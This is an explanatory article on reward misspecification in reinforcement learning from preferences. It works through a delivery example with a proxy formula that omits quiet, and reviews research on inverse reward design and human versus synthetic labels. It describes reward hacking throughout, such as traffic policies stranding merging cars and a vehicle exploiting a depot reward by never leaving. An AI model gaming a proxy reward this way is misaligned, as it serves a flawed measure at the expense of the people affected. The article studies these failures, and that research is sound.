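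Language models, not clinicians, applied the physicians' criteria. When two judges from different model families compared the medical answers without any criteria, both preferred the untrained model's answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. The apparent size of the damage depended on the judge. A judge from the same family as the one that gave the rewards passed answers that the main evaluation judge failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and nearly half afterward.

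## What happens when the designer's objective is itself a poor proxy?

If the designer's formula leaves out something people care about, a model trained on its labels will normally leave it out too. Suppose the people along the delivery route also value quiet, and the intended objective is

R\* = 0.8 f + 0.2 × quiet

Trip B is faster than trip A and much louder:

| Trip | f | Quiet | R\* |
|---|---|---|---|
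| A | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.716 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.592 |

People would clearly prefer A, but every noiseless label favours B. A model that fits these labels perfectly also favours B, however many labels the program adds. Noisy labels don't correct the error. With a multiplier of 10, the program picks B 55% of the time, whereas residents who chose by R\* with the same multiplier would pick A 78% of the time.

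The formula here is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the designer optimises in place of what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking, so one reversed pair like A and B is enough. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) criticises a similar definition, which calls a proxy "hackable" if it ranks any policy above a better one, because such a pair can exist even if training produces a perfectly good policy.

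### An error that more labels can't reduce

The learned model can be wrong about people's wishes because f is wrong, because r̂ copies f badly, or both. For every option,

|R\* − r̂| ≤ |R\* − f| + |f − r̂|

The three scores can be compared only once they are on the same scale, because the labels don't determine r̂'s zero point and sometimes don't determine its unit either. Suppose that after rescaling, r̂ is within 0.01 of f on every trip. Its error on trip B is then at most 0.098 + 0.01 = 0.108. Ten times as many labels might reduce the 0.01 to about 0.003, but the 0.098 would remain because the program computes every new label from the same f.

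A similar bound applies to policies. Call the policy with the highest average R\* the ideal policy, and the one with the highest average r̂ the trained policy. What people lose by getting the trained policy is

loss = [R\*(ideal) − r̂(ideal)] + [r̂(ideal) − r̂(trained)] + [r̂(trained) − R\*(trained)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because the trained policy is the best one under r̂. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap between R\* and r̂, so

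loss ≤ 2 × (largest |R\* − f| + largest |f − r̂|)

If r̂ copies f exactly and the only choice is between A and B, the three brackets are 0.046, −0.02 and 0.098. They add up to 0.124, which is A's lead over B under R\*. The bound gives 0.196.

The bound is often loose, because the option with the largest gap may never come up. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead averages the size of the gap over the situations and actions that a policy encounters. This average is a better guide to the harm, but it changes with the policy, so a small average gap before training doesn't guarantee a small one afterwards.

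Small gaps also add up when a policy collects rewards step by step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a slight error can cause severe misalignment if a reward model treats a means to a goal as valuable in itself. Suppose a vehicle earns 1 point per delivery, and each delivery takes 100 steps. The model wrongly adds 0.05 points for every step at the depot, because loading comes before delivering. Making deliveries earns about 0.01 points per step and waiting at the depot earns 0.05, so the vehicle scores highest by never leaving.

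The two errors can also cancel. If r̂ scored B at 0.64 instead of 0.69, it would rank A first, as people do. But a random error could just as easily raise B's score, and more labels would remove helpful random errors as well as harmful ones. The errors cancel reliably only if something moves r̂ toward people's preferences, such as the pretraining or choice of inputs that let some students beat their labelling formula.

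### How much harm a bad formula does

An omission does the most damage when the missing objective competes with the ones in the formula. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) considers a proxy that rewards only some of the attributes people value, where improving one attribute takes resources from another. If optimisation converges, it pushes every omitted attribute to its minimum. A policy trained on f would give up all remaining quiet for any gain in speed. If quiet is scored from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.2, people can lose at most 0.2 from the missing term. But a second theorem in the paper shows that the outcome can fall below any chosen level if the omitted attribute can get bad enough.

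The standard experiments on this question are in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). The researchers wrote nine faulty reward formulas for four simulators: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained policies on each formula, then scored the policies with another formula that stood for the true objective. That score fell in five of the nine cases.

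Badly weighting the right terms lowered the true reward in one of four formulas, while leaving out or replacing a term lowered it in three of four. The ninth formula, which measured traffic speed only near a merge, also lowered the true reward. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that a designer should worry more about a missing objective than about a slightly wrong weight.

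The pandemic case is closest to the delivery example. The faulty formula included public health and the economy but left out the political cost of restrictions. Policies with larger neural networks imposed restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones. This kept hospital cases and average restrictions low, but people faced strict rules when few were visibly ill. In the traffic case, the formula rewarded average speed instead of short journeys. Small networks learned to merge cars onto the motorway, while larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether, which stranded their passengers but let the other cars drive faster.

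In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues conclude that a designer can't rely on extrapolating from weaker systems. They also found that the faulty and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, even in policies that exploited the fault. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates with the true reward under an ordinary policy, but optimising it leads to a worse policy. The paper reports such correlations in all its test environments, including three from Pan and colleagues.

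Later work helps explain why a proxy that correlates well with the true reward can still produce bad outcomes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) distorts true rewards in different ways and calculates how often the optimised answers would beat the original ones. It finds that errors in scoring the best answers matter much more than errors in scoring the worst. If the proxy is wrong near the top, the win rate can look acceptable under light optimisation and then collapse as optimisation increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once as a proxy is optimised harder. A developer could therefore look for the peak by testing a few strengths of optimisation, but would need to measure R\* to recognise it.

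### Checks that miss the omission

Accuracy on held-out synthetic labels measures only how well r̂ copies f. Suppose the marks for safety, speed, energy saving and quiet are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then f and R\* have a correlation of 0.93 and rank about 12% of random pairs in opposite orders. A perfect copy of f would score 100% on the held-out pairs but about 88% on people's judgements.

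*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the problem by splitting a reward into two parts:

reward = α × true acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious feature

The paper gives an example in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looks predictive on the training data.

Many developers train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This detects uncertainty about f. If the labelled trips vary in noise, the labels will show that noise makes no difference to f, and the models will all give it no weight. If the labelled trips are all equally quiet, the models may disagree about a loud one. The developer can settle that disagreement by running f on the loud trip, but the resulting label won't reflect the noise.

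For each pair, the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use for noiseless labels finds the smallest and largest differences in score, ℓ and u, among all the weights that fit the labels so far. The measured uncertainty is u − ℓ if the two have opposite signs and zero otherwise. Once the program has labelled B as better than A, every remaining set of weights ranks B first, so the uncertainty about this pair is zero. That is correct for someone who wants to recover f, but it would be a mistake to read it as confidence about what residents want.

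Recovery tests have the same limitation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested two insulin formulas, one that prioritizes the patient's health and one that prioritizes the cost of treatment and the risk of death. When a language model labelled the pairs from a realistic written description of each objective, their method recovered both formulas well, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. Those correlations don't measure which formula a patient would choose.

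### Treating the formula as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is the main alternative to copying f. Their model of designers, in which a formula is only evidence about what its designer wants, leads by Bayes' rule to a probability for each possible set of true weights w:

P(w given the written formula) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the formula, and β is again the designer's skill. φ lists how much of each feature, such as grass or dirt, the robot meets when it follows the written formula in the training environment. The product w·φ is the value of that behaviour under w. Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the formulas the designer could have written, so that weights don't become more probable just because they rate all behaviour highly.

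In the paper's example, a robot trains on grass and dirt and later encounters lava. The lava entry in φ is zero during training whichever formula the designer writes, so the lava weight disappears from both the numerator and Z(w), and the robot stays uncertain about that weight.

This uncertainty affects behaviour only if the robot plans for it. Maximising average reward over all the possible weights gives the same plan as using the average weights, which is just another fixed formula. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled sets of weights and had the robot choose the path with the best worst case:

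best path = the path that maximises Σ (lowest score that any sampled w gives to each step)

The experiments used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simple versions, the cautious robot avoided the lava, while a robot that followed the formula literally often crossed it. In another version, two sensors always gave matching readings during training, but in testing one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered as the target.

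A harder version of the experiment resembles training a preference model. The robot received a list of 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer fitted a linear model to scores for 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. The literal robot followed this model, which gave lava arbitrary scores because the examples included none. The cautious robot entered lava less often. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into one of the three known types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

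The same reasoning works for deliveries. Suppose the designer had in mind only trips with a quiet mark of 1, and the possible true objectives are

f + q × (quiet − 1)

where q is −0.2, 0 or 0.2 with equal probability. On average, A scores 0.67 and B 0.69, so B wins as it does under f. In the worst case, A scores 0.65 and B 0.53, so the cautious planner picks A. A model that copies f's labels gives each trip a single score, with no record of which situations the designer had considered.

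However, the planner picks A because B is unfamiliar, and it has no information that people dislike noise. If the designer had considered only trips with a quiet mark of 0, the last factor would be just "quiet". The worst cases would then be 0.49 for A and 0.65 for B, so the planner would pick B, the loud trip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

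Inverse reward design also assumes that the written formula leads to good behaviour in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a robot whose training environment had no lava, but it fails when a formula leads to bad behaviour where the designer tested it, as several did in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

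### Correcting the formula with people's comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that those environments violate the assumption and take another approach. They keep the designer's formula and learn a correction, g, from comparisons made according to R\*:

r̂ = f + g

If f produced the labels, the ideal correction would be zero. With labels from R\*, the ideal correction in the delivery example is 0.2 × (quiet − f), which adds 0.046 to A's score and subtracts 0.098 from B's.

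The method trains a policy on the current reward, compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, updates g, and repeats, so the labels focus on whatever the policy is currently exploiting. The loss function discourages changes where f already agrees with the labels. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the loser's score over raising the winner's, since many faulty formulas score bad behaviour too highly.

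The tests used the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators from the earlier work, plus a small grid world. In all four, the repaired formulas matched or outperformed every alternative, including preference models trained from scratch. They also led to better policies than the reference policy, which could be mediocre. In the insulin task, however, training much longer on the repaired formula made the policy worse. Each result is an average of only three runs.

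A program produced these labels too, by applying Bradley–Terry to the stipulated true reward. The experiments show that a learned model can add an objective missing from f if the labels contain it, but they don't show how well real people would supply it. In a simulator, the experimenter decides what R\* is. In the insulin task, for example, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's expenses as the true objective and health risk as the proxy, while the repair experiments treated health as the true objective and cost as the proxy.

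### Human labels against synthetic labels

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made the most careful comparison of human and synthetic labels. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using 1,000 labelled pairs for each task. For the human labels, 50 people judged each pair and the majority decided. For the synthetic labels, a program compared total task reward. They trained a third set of policies directly on the task reward, and a score of 1 in the table means matching those policies.

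| Task | Labels that agreed in round one | Score after round one, human and synthetic | Score after the last round, human and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 and 0.54 | 0.61 and 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 and 0.69 | 0.80 and 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 and 0.96 | 0.53 and 0.60 |

Human labels worked better at first, possibly because the crowd often declared a tie between two clumsy movements, while the program always picked a winner. Synthetic labels worked better at the end, which Metcalf and colleagues think is because people struggle to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target.

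The task reward both produced the synthetic labels and measured success, which favours those labels. If people wanted something the task reward omits, policies that provided it could have scored worse. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since one policy trained on human labels for walking ran instead, with both feet off the ground. But this kind of test can't distinguish people's mistakes from their real disagreements with f.

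*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) found that human and synthetic labels often disagreed on simulated robot tasks. In a maze task, people considered which way the robot was heading, but the program that produced the synthetic labels didn't. Ordinary reward models did noticeably worse with human labels than with synthetic ones, even on some easy tasks. In the mazes, policies trained on human labels averaged 20 points with an ordinary reward model and 49 with one that considers the whole sequence of movements. Policies trained on the task reward averaged 59.

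Kim and colleagues also had people compare the trained policies directly, and these evaluators preferred the policies from the sequence model. This is closer to a test against R\*, although the evaluators were the researchers themselves, who also provided the labels.

Human labels sometimes work better than synthetic ones. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one combination of the sequence model and a training algorithm did much worse with synthetic labels than with human ones. In the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones, except on the four-legged Ant, where human labels did better.

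Some of the difference comes from human error. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) estimates that human labellers make mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Adding errors at that rate to synthetic labels had little effect in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Disagreement between people is another possible cause. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which used synthetic labels for its main experiments, suggests that crowd labels may mix several sets of preferences, which methods designed for a single labeller fit poorly.

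### Comparisons that isolate the model's contribution

If a policy trained on r̂ pleases people more than the designer expected, the improvement could come from information in r̂ about what people want, an easier training signal, or a poor choice of weights in f. A developer can separate these explanations by training policies on alternative rewards with the same data, compute and algorithm, and having people judge the results.

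| Alternative to r̂ | If it does as well as r̂ | If r̂ does better |
|---|---|---|
| Train the policy on f directly | The policy didn't need a learned model | r̂ is easier to learn from, or departs from f in a useful way |
| Train on f after shaping and rescaling it | The advantage came from the form of the training signal | A better signal of this kind doesn't explain the advantage |
| Fit a weighted sum of f's marks to the same labels | A larger network adds nothing useful | The network's flexibility, inputs or pretraining matter |
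| Refit f's weights to human judgements | The designer chose poor weights | The marks omit something, or a weighted sum is the wrong form |

Metcalf et al. and Kim et al. both included the first comparison, but judged it mainly by the task reward. If r̂ does better by that measure, it has provided a better training signal. If it does better only when people judge the results, the developer should look for another source of information about people's wishes.

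New weights can correct some of f's mistakes. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, A scores 0.76 and B 0.66, so the formula ranks A first even though it doesn't include noise. But no weights on safety, speed and energy saving can distinguish a trip at noon from one at three in the morning if both have the same three marks.

The developer can also change f's weights, relabel the same pairs, and train r̂ again from the same starting point. If r̂'s rankings change as f's do, the labels are causing the change. If r̂ still preferred quiet trips after every change of weights, that preference would have to come from elsewhere, such as pretraining, or from a correlation between quietness and all the marks in f. Comparing trips with identical marks would help rule out such a correlation.

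The most direct test is to ask people about pairs that r̂ and f rank differently, since pairs they rank the same way can't favour either one. Suppose r̂ and f disagree on 10% of pairs, and people side with r̂ on 120 out of 200 of these. That is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so r̂'s departures from f are probably improvements. Using r̂ instead of f would then raise agreement with people by about 2 percentage points over all pairs. A result near 50% would mean that the departures were no better than chance, and a result well below 50% would mean that r̂ was worse than f.

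The developer should repeat the test on trips that the trained policies actually choose, because errors at the top of r̂'s ranking do the most damage. The judges also need to experience whatever f might omit. Residents who hear the vans at night can compare A with B properly, but contractors watching silent video clips may well pick B, which the formula also scores higher.
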